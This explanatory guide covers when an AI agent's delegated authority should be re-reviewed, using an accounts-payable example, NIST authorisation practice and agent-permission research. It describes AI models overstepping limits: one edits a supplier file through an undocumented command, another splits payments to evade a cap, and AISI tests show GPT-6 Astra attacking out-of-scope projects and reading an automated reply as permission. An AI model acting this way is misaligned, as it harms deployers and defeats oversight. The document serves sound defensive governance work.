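# When an AI Agent's Authority Should Be Reviewed Again: Incidents, Model Updates, Deteriorating Evaluations, and Changes in Law or Contract

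## What an AI agent is authorised to do, and why an approval goes out of date

An AI agent is an AI model, together with its instructions, memory and tools, that can take actions as well as produce text. A program that opens a payment system and pays an invoice is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to pay it. Usually, a vendor supplies the model or the product built on it, and a separate organisation, the deployer, puts the agent to work and is accountable for what it is allowed to do.

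Delegating authority to an agent means letting its actions count as the deployer's own. When the agent pays a supplier, the money leaves the deployer's account just as if a clerk had released it. The deployer therefore has to set a limit on what the agent may do on its behalf, called the delegated boundary. The deployer bases this limit on the model, tools, test results, laws and contracts at the time, all of which can change while the permission stays in place.

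In this hypothetical example, a company lets an agent handle its accounts payable. The agent may pay invoices up to 5,000 euros to suppliers already on file, and it may draft emails but not send them. It runs on a vendor's model, which the company accesses through an alias, a model name that the vendor can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. Before approving the agent, the company ran it through 600 test tasks. The agent took 6 out-of-scope actions, or one per hundred tasks, and the company accepted that rate.

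The person who approves an agent sets a ceiling, the most authority the agent can be given, and only that person can raise it. The agent's active authority is the part it may use at present. Suppose an agent is approved with a payment limit of 5,000 euros, and the company lowers the limit to 1,000 after a bad week. The ceiling is still 5,000, but the active authority is now 1,000. The staff who run the agent could restore the 5,000 limit if the terms of the approval let them, but raising it to 6,000 would need a new decision from the person who gave the approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses these two terms as the basis for a formal model of permission for agents that change after deployment.

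### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang distinguish three things people may mean when they ask what an agent "can do". Competence is what the agent can work out. The accounts-payable agent may be able to establish that an invoice for 7,000 euros is genuine and overdue. Affordance is what its tools let it attempt. If the payment form accepts any amount, the agent can enter 7,000. Authority is what the surrounding system permits. A payment system that rejects anything above 5,000 euros will stop the transfer.

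A rule can be placed in an agent's tools, its instructions or the surrounding system. The company could enforce its ban on sending emails by giving the agent a drafting tool that has no send function. If it only wrote the ban into the agent's instructions, neither the tools nor the surrounding system would enforce it, and the ban would hold only as long as the model followed it.

The three can also change separately. A vendor's new model may make the agent more competent overnight, and a software update may add a send button to the email tool. Zhang and Zhang hold that greater competence does not by itself justify a wider boundary. That seems right, because good results suggest that the agent will use its authority well on ordinary invoices but don't show whether it would resist an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in one.

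An agent's authority can be wider than anyone intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 joint guidance of six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example. An organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, although the organisation wanted it only to install patches.

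An approval goes out of date when any of this changes. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. Later it stores untrusted tool output as a rule for future use, or replaces a local test routine with one that calls a network service, or hands the next phase to a second agent that releases software. If the old permission carries over, access to the code, the network and the release system passes to something the user never evaluated. In their most awkward case, the model and its tools stay exactly the same, but the work moves from editing and testing the code to publishing it, so the next action reaches a remote system. Zhang and Zhang present this as their own inference, so it illustrates what can happen but does not measure how often.

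### Review by the calendar and review by event

A deployer can re-examine an old approval on a scheduled date or because something has happened. This re-review ends in a decision to keep, narrow, suspend, withdraw or widen the authorisation. A trigger is an event or measurement that means the deployer must carry out a re-review. The six agencies use the word differently, for the conditions that set an agent to work.

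Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, US federal agencies had to certify and accredit their computer systems every three years. Route Fifty (2009), a news outlet for state and local government, reported that the State Department's security chief, John Streufert, counted 95,000 pages of reports over six years at $1,400 a page. Much of the data was out of date by the time the department produced it. Nextgov's *Compliance focus is hampering cybersecurity, critics say* (2009) puts the department's cost at $133 million for about 150 major systems, or nearly $900,000 a system. At a Senate hearing that autumn, Senator Thomas Carper mocked the idea that "a snapshot of agency preparedness every three years" would defend critical networks.

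This testimony comes from one department at one hearing, and it does not measure whether more frequent review would have stopped any attack. It does support the narrower point that a file can be complete, expensive and compliant and still describe a system as it used to be.

In November 2013 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, dropped the three-year rule for agencies that monitor their systems continuously. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) reprints the office's answer and explains what replaced the rule. The three worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security guidelines for federal systems. NIST later incorporated the paper into *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37 Revision 2.

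Under "ongoing authorization", a senior official reviews a system's monitoring results at fixed intervals. As an illustration, Dempsey and colleagues suggest weekly reviews for systems where a failure would do most damage, every two weeks for the middle group and monthly for the rest. When a trigger occurs, the official reviews the system immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled review. A full reauthorisation may follow if the event has pushed the risk above what the organisation tolerates, though the official can limit it to the matter that caused it.

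An organisation may work this way only if the system has first passed a complete review from scratch and a monitoring programme checks its safeguards at set intervals. If the monitoring is insufficient, NIST allows the official to set a maximum period for the authorisation. It also lists failure to maintain effective monitoring as a possible ground for rescinding an authorisation. A company that cannot monitor its agent closely therefore has good reason to put an end date on the approval, to compensate for the missing monitoring.

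The authorising official makes the decision. This is a senior official or executive who formally takes responsibility for operating the system and is the only person who may accept its risk. The official can delegate the daily work to a representative, but not the decision or the signature. The system's owner assembles the evidence for the official to judge, but may not fill the official's role. NIST (2021) explains in its FAQ on the authorisation step that this separation removes a conflict of interest between authorising the system and managing it. In a company, the same rule would prevent a team from approving an accounts-payable agent that reduces its own workload.

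Question 29 of those answers and Appendix F of the framework list the same eight events that might prompt a review. NIST wrote them as examples for information systems in general. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent of each for the constructed company.

| NIST's trigger | What it could be for the accounts-payable agent |
| --- | --- |
| New information about a threat, vulnerability, privacy risk or impact | Researchers publish a way to hide instructions in PDF invoices |
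| More findings or deficiencies from monitoring | Weekly checks turn up more payments booked to the wrong supplier |
| New mission or business requirements | The company wants the agent to handle refunds as well |
| A change of authorising official | The finance director who approved the agent leaves |
| A significant change in risk assessment findings | Auditors now rate payment fraud as much likelier |
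| Significant changes to the system, its shared safeguards or its surroundings | The vendor points the alias to a new model |
| Changes in the supply chain that affect security or privacy | The vendor starts passing data to a new subcontractor |
| Exceeding the organisation's own thresholds | Out-of-scope actions pass a number that the company fixed in advance |

A change of official is perhaps the least obvious reason to review an authorisation, since the system itself may be unchanged, but the person who accepted the risk no longer holds the post. Under NIST's guidance, the successor reads the file and either signs to accept the risk, sets new terms or starts a fresh authorisation.

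Most disputes will probably be about the word "significant". NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect the security or privacy of the system. Its examples include a new or upgraded application and a new or modified law, but each counts only if it meets that definition, and every organisation sets its own criteria for deciding. A new model behind an alias looks much like an upgraded application, but the deployer still has to judge whether the change is significant. NIST expects organisations to handle most changes through ordinary monitoring, without a new authorisation. The deployer therefore has to decide before the event how much weight each trigger deserves.

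### When nobody looks again

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains a hypothetical scenario close to the accounts-payable case. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it evaluates these permissions "only at initial deployment". Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's results and accept its actions without checking them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because each action carries a trusted agent's identity.

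The original grant of authority was too broad, so a careful first review might have prevented much of this. But part of the danger grew afterwards, as the other agents began to depend on the procurement agent. That could have happened without a new model or a new permission for the procurement agent, and a deployer who watched only that agent would have missed it.

A second scenario shows the same fault over a shorter period. A customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up, and the software saves that approval for later use. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions, because nothing checks the permission again when they are used.

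For agents in operation, the six agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request, through one central point that holds the rules. They want operators to log changes in an agent's identity and privileges and audit them regularly for drift. They also recommend evaluating agents continuously, using the results to decide when to widen an agent's scope or roll back its autonomy after failures, and restricting its permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Agents should not be able to modify their own privileges.

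Checking every request would have closed the gap in the customer-support scenario, but it would do less for the procurement agent. Such a check compares a request with the rule in force, so if the rule is out of date, a harmful request can pass every time. Somebody still has to review the rule. The guidance is less specific than NIST about when to do so. It calls for regular audits without naming an interval, and has no comparable list of events. It is stricter about where to use agents, recommending them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to a company's bank account may already fail that standard.

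There are four kinds of trigger for reviewing the accounts-payable agent's authority. The first is an incident, in which the agent crosses its boundary or nearly does, for instance by trying to pay a supplier who is not on file. The second is a change to the system. Once the vendor points the alias to a new model, the results of the 600 test tasks apply to an agent that is no longer running. The third is a deteriorating evaluation, either because repeated tests come back worse than 6 in 600 or because the tests no longer separate safe agents from unsafe ones. The fourth is a new law or contract term, which can change what the company may let an agent do in its name even if the agent works as it did on the day of approval.

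## What an authorisation must record so that a change can be noticed

Suppose the approval for the accounts-payable agent identifies its model only by alias, and the vendor later points that alias to a newer model. The alias in the approval still matches the one in the running system, so nobody has a reason to review the approval. The company could notice the change if the approval also recorded the snapshot, which is the fixed, dated version of the model that the company tested, and if the vendor reported which snapshot was in use.

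Any other change can likewise lead to a re-review only if the authorisation record, which states what the company authorised and on what evidence, names the thing that changed.

### The fields of the record

Zhang and Zhang describe an agent's state by seven components: the model, the instructions and control logic around it, its stored knowledge, its tools, the agents it delegates to, the phase of the task, and the controls that enforce its limits. A deployer needs to record at least four more items, because the approval also depends on test results, laws, contracts and a person who accepted the risk. The table lists all eleven for the accounts-payable agent.

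| Field | Entry for the accounts-payable agent | Change that the entry exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and snapshot | The alias, and the snapshot behind it on the day of the tests | The vendor moves the alias |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the text, with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does) | Someone edits the text |
| Tools and credentials | Invoice reader, payment form and email drafting tool, with versions and input fields; one payment login | An update adds an input field, or the agent gains a login |
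| Memory | Notes on suppliers' contacts and invoice layouts, but no payment rules | The agent stores a note that alters how it pays |
| Sub-agents | None | The agent hands work to another agent |
| Task phase | Reading, matching and paying supplier invoices | The work extends to refunds |
| Safeguards | The payment system rejects amounts above 5,000 euros and suppliers not on file | Someone relaxes a check |
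| Test results | 600 tasks on 2 March, 6 out-of-scope actions, invoices in English and German | Repeat tests come back worse, or the invoices no longer resemble the test set |
| Legal basis | The laws that the company checked, with the date | A new law or ruling |
| Contract terms | The vendor's terms of use and the bank's terms for automated payments, with version numbers | Either party revises its terms |
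| Owner | The finance director, who accepted the risk | The director leaves the post |

To recognise an incident, the company also needs to record the agent's ceiling and its active authority at each date. Otherwise it can't tell whether a payment of 3,000 euros was routine or a breach of a temporary 1,000-euro limit.

Some entries in an authorisation need more detail than a name and a version number. *SchemaCaps* (2026) addresses tool updates that are compatible with existing uses but widen what an agent can do. For example, a payment form might gain an optional field for an alternative bank account. Every old request would still work, but the agent could now redirect money. *SchemaCaps* proposes storing a hash of the tool's input fields in the grant, along with the customer's own list of which fields carry authority. A field missing from that list counts as carrying authority until the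 customer decides otherwise. The method doesn't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if its input fields stay the same.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a template for a tool entry that also records the permitted operations, an expiry time and the publisher's signature, but presents it only as an illustration, not as a tested design.

Credentials need their own entry because, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out, a call through an unchanged tool can create a new account, login or entitlement. The list of tools would not show this new access, so the company should check the credentials entry against the systems that issue access rights.

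The authorisation should also record the conditions attached to each credential. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting software act on a user's behalf, the contents of an access token stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose treating delegation more like a contract, with conditions that the system checks at each use. In one of their examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the corporate network.

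Memory is harder to record, since its contents may change many times a day. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even a legitimate note can become unsafe when the agent reuses it with more authority or in a wider setting than it originally had. For example, "This supplier's invoices have been accurate so far" is a harmless remark, but it becomes unsafe if the agent treats it as a rule for skipping the invoice check. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store information from permission to use it in later decisions. The record can likewise state what the agent may use its memory for.

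The task phase matters most where a permission was meant to be temporary. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a paper on coding agents, proposes that a temporary permission should end with the work that justified it, and that any later use should need a new grant. If the company let its agent issue refunds for one recalled product, the entry would return to supplier invoices once those refunds were finished.

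### The ceiling and the transition envelope

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes a ceiling, an initial active authority and a transition envelope at the start. The ceiling, B, is a set of protected effects, such as payments of up to 5,000 euros to suppliers on file. The initial active authority, P(0), is part of that set. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change to the system after which the grant may stay in force without re-review.

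While the agent is at work, the software that runs it can propose a different active authority. A proposal to narrow it takes effect at once. A proposal to widen it, or to exchange one permission for another, must satisfy evidence conditions in the grant. In every case a monitor outside the agent's control then applies what the paper calls a clamp:

P(t) = P(proposed) ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only what is in both sets remains. If, after six good weeks, the software proposes payments of up to 8,000 euros, the clamp reduces that limit to 5,000 euros.

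The transition envelope works independently of these amounts. The monitor records every change it observes after the grant begins, and if one is not on the list of allowed changes, it suspends the grant before the next protected action. The company might allow new supplier notes and any update to the invoice reader that leaves its input fields alone, but not a new snapshot, a new tool or a sub-agent. If the alias then moves to a new snapshot, the agent has to stop because nobody has approved the changed system to make payments. This applies even if the next payment is 40 euros, far below the ceiling, to a supplier the agent has paid for years.

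After any change, the company therefore has to ask whether the grant is still valid and, separately, how much authority may be active. If a permitted change leads the software to propose too much authority, the clamp corrects this without involving anyone. A change outside the envelope may still need a person's decision, even if every possible effect stays below the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang prove a theorem about the ceiling, which they call non-amplification. Write Req(a) for the effects that an action a requests, as verified by the monitor, and Eff(S, a) for the effects it really has when the system is in state S. The theorem assumes that:

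1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than its verified request shows, so Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), where ⊆ means "is contained in".
3. All active authority, including any that the agent hands to another agent, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

Under these assumptions, no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users issued. The proof is a single chain, because the monitor admits an action only if its request lies within the active authority:

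Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet in practice. If an update makes the payment form send a copy of each payment to an outside service, the form does more than its request shows, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even where it holds, the theorem doesn't establish that an action serves the user's purpose. It also doesn't rule out an agent reading a confidential contract under one permission and disclosing its contents in a message sent under another. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing the ceiling, which the deployer has to set low enough for the guarantee to be useful but not so low that it keeps stopping useful work.

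Good performance can justify using more of the authority below the ceiling, but it matters who produces the evidence. Suppose the company cuts the payment limit from 5,000 to 1,000 euros and restores it automatically after 200 payments without a complaint. This protects against honest mistakes by the agent. But a fraudster who controlled the agent could have it make 200 small, correct payments first, so the limit on fraud would still be 5,000 euros. To make 1,000 euros a firm limit, the company must require something the agent cannot supply before restoring the old one, such as a signature from the financial controller. Zhang and Zhang also warn that active authority tends to rise to the ceiling as good results accumulate, and suggest dropping permissions that the agent has not used for a while.

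They sort the changes that a monitor should watch into six classes. The examples in the second column apply them to the accounts-payable agent.

| Class of change | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control state | A new snapshot or edited instructions | Something different now selects the actions | Measure the agent again; continue only if the envelope allows the change |
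| Capability | A new tool or login, or changed tool code | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Recalculate active authority, then narrow it or request a specific grant |
| Delegation | A second agent takes over invoice matching | An agent that nobody evaluated may use the authority | Give the second agent less authority and tie it to the subtask |
| Task or phase | The work moves from drafting emails to sending them | The next action may be irreversible | Tie authority to the phase, with an explicit gate between phases |
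| Trust context | Text from an invoice becomes a stored rule | An outsider may redirect the agent without any visible change to model or tools | Track where content came from, limit what persists, review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone relaxes the 5,000-euro check | The control that made the grant safe is weaker | Stop, and allow changes only through a channel outside the agent's reach |

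The classes overlap. For example, a stored rule taken from an invoice changes both the trust context and the control state. Permitted changes can also add up to something nobody would have permitted. In one of the paper's examples, an agent adds a software library and later edits a configuration file. Each step is permitted, but together they open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and describe it as the main open problem of their model. This drift is a reason for the company to compare the running system with the one it approved, and not just with last week's version.

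### Evidence that is genuine but no longer applies

The company's test report will always be a true account of what the agent did on 2 March. Whether it supports today's permission is another matter. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a model of authorisation on this distinction. Evidence e counts at time t only if it meets both parts of this condition:

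Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X(t))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and X(t) is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Valid evidence is sound in itself, for example because it is authentic and has not expired. Applicable evidence comes from conditions that still hold. Evidence that is both valid and applicable can support claims about the agent. The deployer's policy turns those claims into active authority below a fixed ceiling. Once the alias moves, the results of the 600 tasks are still valid but no longer applicable.

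Evidence can also stop applying even if the agent doesn't change. The table's entry for test results lists invoices in English and German. If the company buys a Polish firm and routes its invoices to the agent, the test results provide little evidence of how the agent will handle them. A transition envelope that lists only changes to the agent would not cover this change. The record must therefore include the conditions of each test, because otherwise nobody can tell when a result has stopped applying.

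Shajari also separates changes that are relevant to authorisation from the smaller group that alter the agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a particular order for $8,000 has the compliance clearance it needs. If someone then withdraws the clearance, that order may no longer go ahead, but the agent's general authority does not change. Zhou and Zhang (2026) give a similar case in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, in which a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. For the accounts-payable agent, a query about one supplier's bank details should put that supplier's invoices on hold without reopening the whole authorisation.

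Shajari tested the model on an open-source trading program with one set of trading rules and a simulated broker. The main results were:

- The system passed an authorised share order to the broker and blocked an options order and an undeclared type of trade.
- After a model swap, the agent's authority shrank.
- When the market entered a condition that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, although the agent itself had not changed. Authority returned when the market did.
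- Given the same evidence, a cautious policy set a limit of $1,000 without live trading, and a more tolerant one set $5,000 with live trading.
- A change to the dashboard's colour theme had no effect on authority.
- The system rejected an order approved before a cut in authority when the agent tried to place it afterwards.

These results show that the software follows its design. They are weak evidence about how well the design would work elsewhere, since the same research effort produced the framework, the program and the scenarios, and the study did not compare the design with a well-built alternative. The tests also left out the withdrawn clearance case, where a change matters but general authority stays the same. Shajari has two pending patent applications in this area.

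Perhaps the most useful result for a deployer is that the two policies led to different permissions from identical evidence. A record of only the test results and the permission therefore leaves out the reasoning that connects them. The company should record that reasoning too, for instance that it accepts 6 out-of-scope actions in 600 tasks as long as no single payment can exceed 5,000 euros. A successor can then see which part of the reasoning a change has undermined.

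Shajari calls Zhang and Zhang's work the closest parallel, but the two systems would respond differently to the moved alias. With the envelope described above, Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends the grant. Shajari's system determines which evidence still applies and recalculates the permissions, which might let the agent keep reading invoices and drafting emails but not pay. Shajari's approach is less disruptive, but it requires the company to have recorded which test supports which permission.

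### Simpler rules for voiding a grant

Many deployers will want a rule that is easier to run than either model. Zhang and Zhang compare several common rules by asking which changes leave a grant in force under each. The table applies four of these rules to the accounts-payable agent and adds the transition envelope.

| Rule | What it misses | What it interrupts needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the grant for the whole session | Every change | Nothing |
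| Confirm every action | Little, provided that someone reads each request | Every routine payment |
| Void the grant on any byte-level change | Changes outside the data it covers | A new supplier note or a corrected typing error |
| Void the grant when the tool list changes | Changes to instructions, memory, sub-agents, task phase and safeguards | A harmless tool update |
| Use a transition envelope | Changes that nobody observes, and harmful combinations of permitted ones | Harmless changes that nobody thought to list |

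Having a clerk confirm every action could suit an agent that makes five payments a week. If the agent makes several hundred a day, the clerk will probably start approving them without reading them, and the procedure will no longer provide protection even though it looks the same.

The byte-level rule is strict, but it detects changes only in the data it covers. A fingerprint of the agent's files stays the same when the work moves from drafting emails to sending them, and the company can't fingerprint a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The agent would also lose its grant each time it saved a note about a supplier.

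*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) works out the tool-list rule in detail. Each agent carries a certificate that records its provider, model and version, and a hash of its tools and their permissions. If the running agent's tools no longer match that hash, the agent loses access. The hash deliberately excludes memory and preferences, which avoids the constant interruptions of the byte-level rule but would also let a poisoned supplier note through. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change how one works without triggering the check.

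The tool-list rule is probably the best of the four simpler rules for a company with few staff to start with, because software can apply it automatically and new tools are an obvious source of new effects. It would not have caught the Polish invoices or the move to refunds, so someone would still have to watch the other fields.

### When nobody observes the change

Every rule that responds to change depends on someone or something observing the change. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which this fails. A coding agent may edit files and run tests, but it has no network access. The software around it then reloads its settings and adds a network service without notifying the monitor. The agent runs a test whose output goes to the new server. The monitor applies its rule correctly, but to an outdated description of the system, so it admits the test as an ordinary local one and would do so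 every time.

Shajari's model has the same weakness, because authority stays unchanged until the system has observed and processed a change. The trading tests could not measure this risk, since the experimenter fed each change directly to the program.

It is also unclear how often such failures happen. Zhang and Zhang took no measurements in deployed systems, but they propose a study that would count how often old grants persist through changes, how often an action then exceeds the original limits, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to authorise again. Without these figures, a deployer can't know whether a detailed envelope is worth maintaining for a particular agent.

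For each field of the record, a company can at least add how it observes that item and when it last did so. A script could compare the hash of the instructions every night. For the safeguards, someone could submit a test payment of 5,001 euros each month and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The snapshot is harder to observe because, as Zhang and Zhang note, changes on the provider's side may be hidden, so the company has to rely on the vendor's word or its own tests. If the company cannot observe a field, it should say so in the record and give the approval an end date, as NIST allows where monitoring is insufficient.

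## Vendor model updates: how they reach customers, and what authority a new model inherits

The accounts-payable company can choose which snapshot its agent runs on, but eventually it will have to let a different model fill in the payment form. The way the change reaches the company determines how much time it has to examine the new model first.

### How a deployer's model changes

In the simplest case, the company chooses when to switch and replaces the old snapshot's name in its settings with the new one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models first and compare outputs, latency and cost. That list does not include reviewing the agent's authority, even though a new model can process invoices as well as the old one and still attempt actions with its tools that the old one never attempted.

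When a customer uses an alias, the vendor chooses the day the model behind it changes. Switching to an alias also may not help a customer whose snapshot is being retired. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using a retiring snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would keep working, which model it would point to, and whether switching to it was a safe migration. By November 2026, OpenAI listed the same shutdown date, 11 December, for both the alias and the snapshot, so switching would have given the customer no extra time. If the alias had stayed in service, it would have sent the customer's work to a model the customer had not tested.

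Cloud platforms add automatic upgrades, in which the platform replaces the model version behind a customer's installation. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. The July 2025 version of its *Model retirements* marked the GPT-4.5 preview "No Auto-upgrades", so customers had to change models themselves. It gave 14 July as the retirement date and GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Microsoft also warned that some models have only a retirement date, with no deprecation period before it.

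Snowflake, a data platform, lets requests to a retired model fail. According to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, requests that still named Claude Opus 4 after 1 May would stop working. This is the safer default for an agent with access to money because it keeps an untested model from making payments, though suppliers may get paid late.

Companies that buy finished software may have even less control, since the software's vendor picks the model. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that the vendor may substitute a new model, widen its access to customer information or switch on features that nobody considered in the original review, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. It advises companies to keep each change notice with the review decision that followed.

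Retirement has the clearest published rules of any route. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. It emails customers who are using the model and publishes the shutdown date in a field that software can query, so a company can have a script check it every night.

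GPT-5 received the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI does not explain the shorter period on its page.

The replacement a vendor recommends can change during the notice period. A reply in the forum thread quotes GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 would have had to decide whether to start again. An August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends GPT Image 2 to customers whose older image models would shut down on 1 December. On 10 November, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire GPT Image 2 as well.

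A vendor may also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. In October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from Codex, its coding agent, and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. GPT-5.5 was not on the November list of shutdowns for the API, the interface that customers' own software uses to call a model. The authorisation record therefore needs to name both the model and the product through which the company uses it.

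A customer may have to replace other parts of an agent at the same time as its model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the date for shutting down its Agent Builder and its stored, reusable prompts, and told customers of its evaluation service to move their tests elsewhere. A company that had built an agent on GPT-5 using all three services, and left every change to the deadline, would have changed the agent's instructions, test system and model within eleven days. If the agent then behaved differently, the company would find it hard to tell which change was responsible.

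Routing or fallback sends only some requests to another model, perhaps because it is cheaper or the usual one is overloaded. The approval then covers only one of the two models acting. Even models in the same family can behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report released with that model, shows that three GPT-5.6 models made unauthorised transactions at different rates in deliberately difficult office tasks: 38.0% for Sol, 33.5% for Luna and 24.6% for Terra. A fallback may therefore behave better than the main model, but tests of one don't cover the other. The company should test every model that may answer and log which one took each action. If it can't, it should have the agent wait when the approved model is unavailable.

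Finally, a vendor may temporarily withdraw a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused internal work with it that did not yet meet strengthened security requirements. That pause affected OpenAI's own staff, but a customer whose agent lost its model would likewise need to decide what does the work in the meantime and check whether the controls around the model had changed by the time it returned.

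### The argument against silent widening

A vendor's new model doesn't alter the deployer's list of permissions, so it is easy to conclude that the agent's authority has stayed the same. The argument against that conclusion has four steps:

1. The company writes its permissions over tools. The agent may use the invoice reader, the payment form and the email drafting tool.
2. What an agent can achieve with a tool depends on the model that operates it.
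3. An unchanged list of tools can therefore permit more after an update than it did before.
4. Nobody at the company decided to permit the additional effects.

If all four hold, silent widening has occurred, meaning that the agent is using approved tools to produce new effects that no one approved.

Suppose the payment form passes the agent's entries to the accounting system through a connection that also accepts a command for editing the supplier file. The tool's description doesn't mention the command, and the old model never used it in 600 test tasks. The new model tries to pay an invoice for 2,300 euros and gets an error because the supplier's bank account is closed. It works out from the error message that the command exists, replaces the account number in the file with the one printed on the invoice, and pays. The payment system accepts the payment because the amount is below 5,000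 euros and the supplier is on file.

If the invoice is genuine, the supplier gets its money sooner. If it came from a fraudster, the company has paid the fraudster and will keep doing so, because every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account. The edit also weakens the ceiling, because "suppliers on file" is a useful limit only while the agent can't change the file.

In Zhang and Zhang's terms, the tool already afforded this edit and the update added the competence to find it, but nobody had given the authority to make it. Their proof about the ceiling doesn't cover the edit, which bypassed the monitor.

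The first step is the weakest part of the argument. A company can define permissions by effect instead of by tool. If the accounting system itself blocks edits to the supplier file from the agent's login, it will block them whichever model is using that login. Companies should do this wherever they can, but it only works for effects that somebody thought to rule out. A resourceful model might settle an invoice for 8,000 euros with two payments of 4,000, each of which is permitted. The company can add a limit per invoice once it has seen this workaround, but a more capable model is also more likely to find the next one.

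The first review should have found the command that the company left open. A critic could therefore argue that the company had authorised the edit all along, and that the update merely exposed a careless review. But the company also relied on 600 tasks in which the old model made no such edit.

### Two models with the same access

The second step, that the result depends on the model, is an empirical claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has run relevant comparisons.

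AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and gave several OpenAI models the same starting access and the same goal of taking control of a protected part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

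The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Still, those conditions don't explain why one model always failed and its successor always succeeded. After the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Its concern was attacks from outside, but a deployer's assessment of its own agent can also become outdated because the available models have changed.

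In Zero Energy the models had orders to break in, so the test measured ability. AISI's comparison, published on 28 September 2026, examined what models do without such orders. AISI placed them in simulations of difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The exercise did not call for an attack on anyone outside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

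These percentages don't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and other AI models simulated the response to every tool call, so no run touched a real system. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI also modelled the test on earlier attacks, so it was checking for a known failure.

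OpenAI's system card reports a lower figure for AISI's test: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. Neither account explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Deployers control their own instructions, so they can make such restrictions explicit too, but wording that was clear enough for the old model may be too loose for the new one.

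A new model can expose a weakness in the surrounding procedure that didn't matter with the old one. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Suppose the accounts-payable agent can send questions to a mailbox that automatically replies "Thank you, please proceed as usual", but the old model never wrote to it. Nobody would have tested how the agent responds to that reply.

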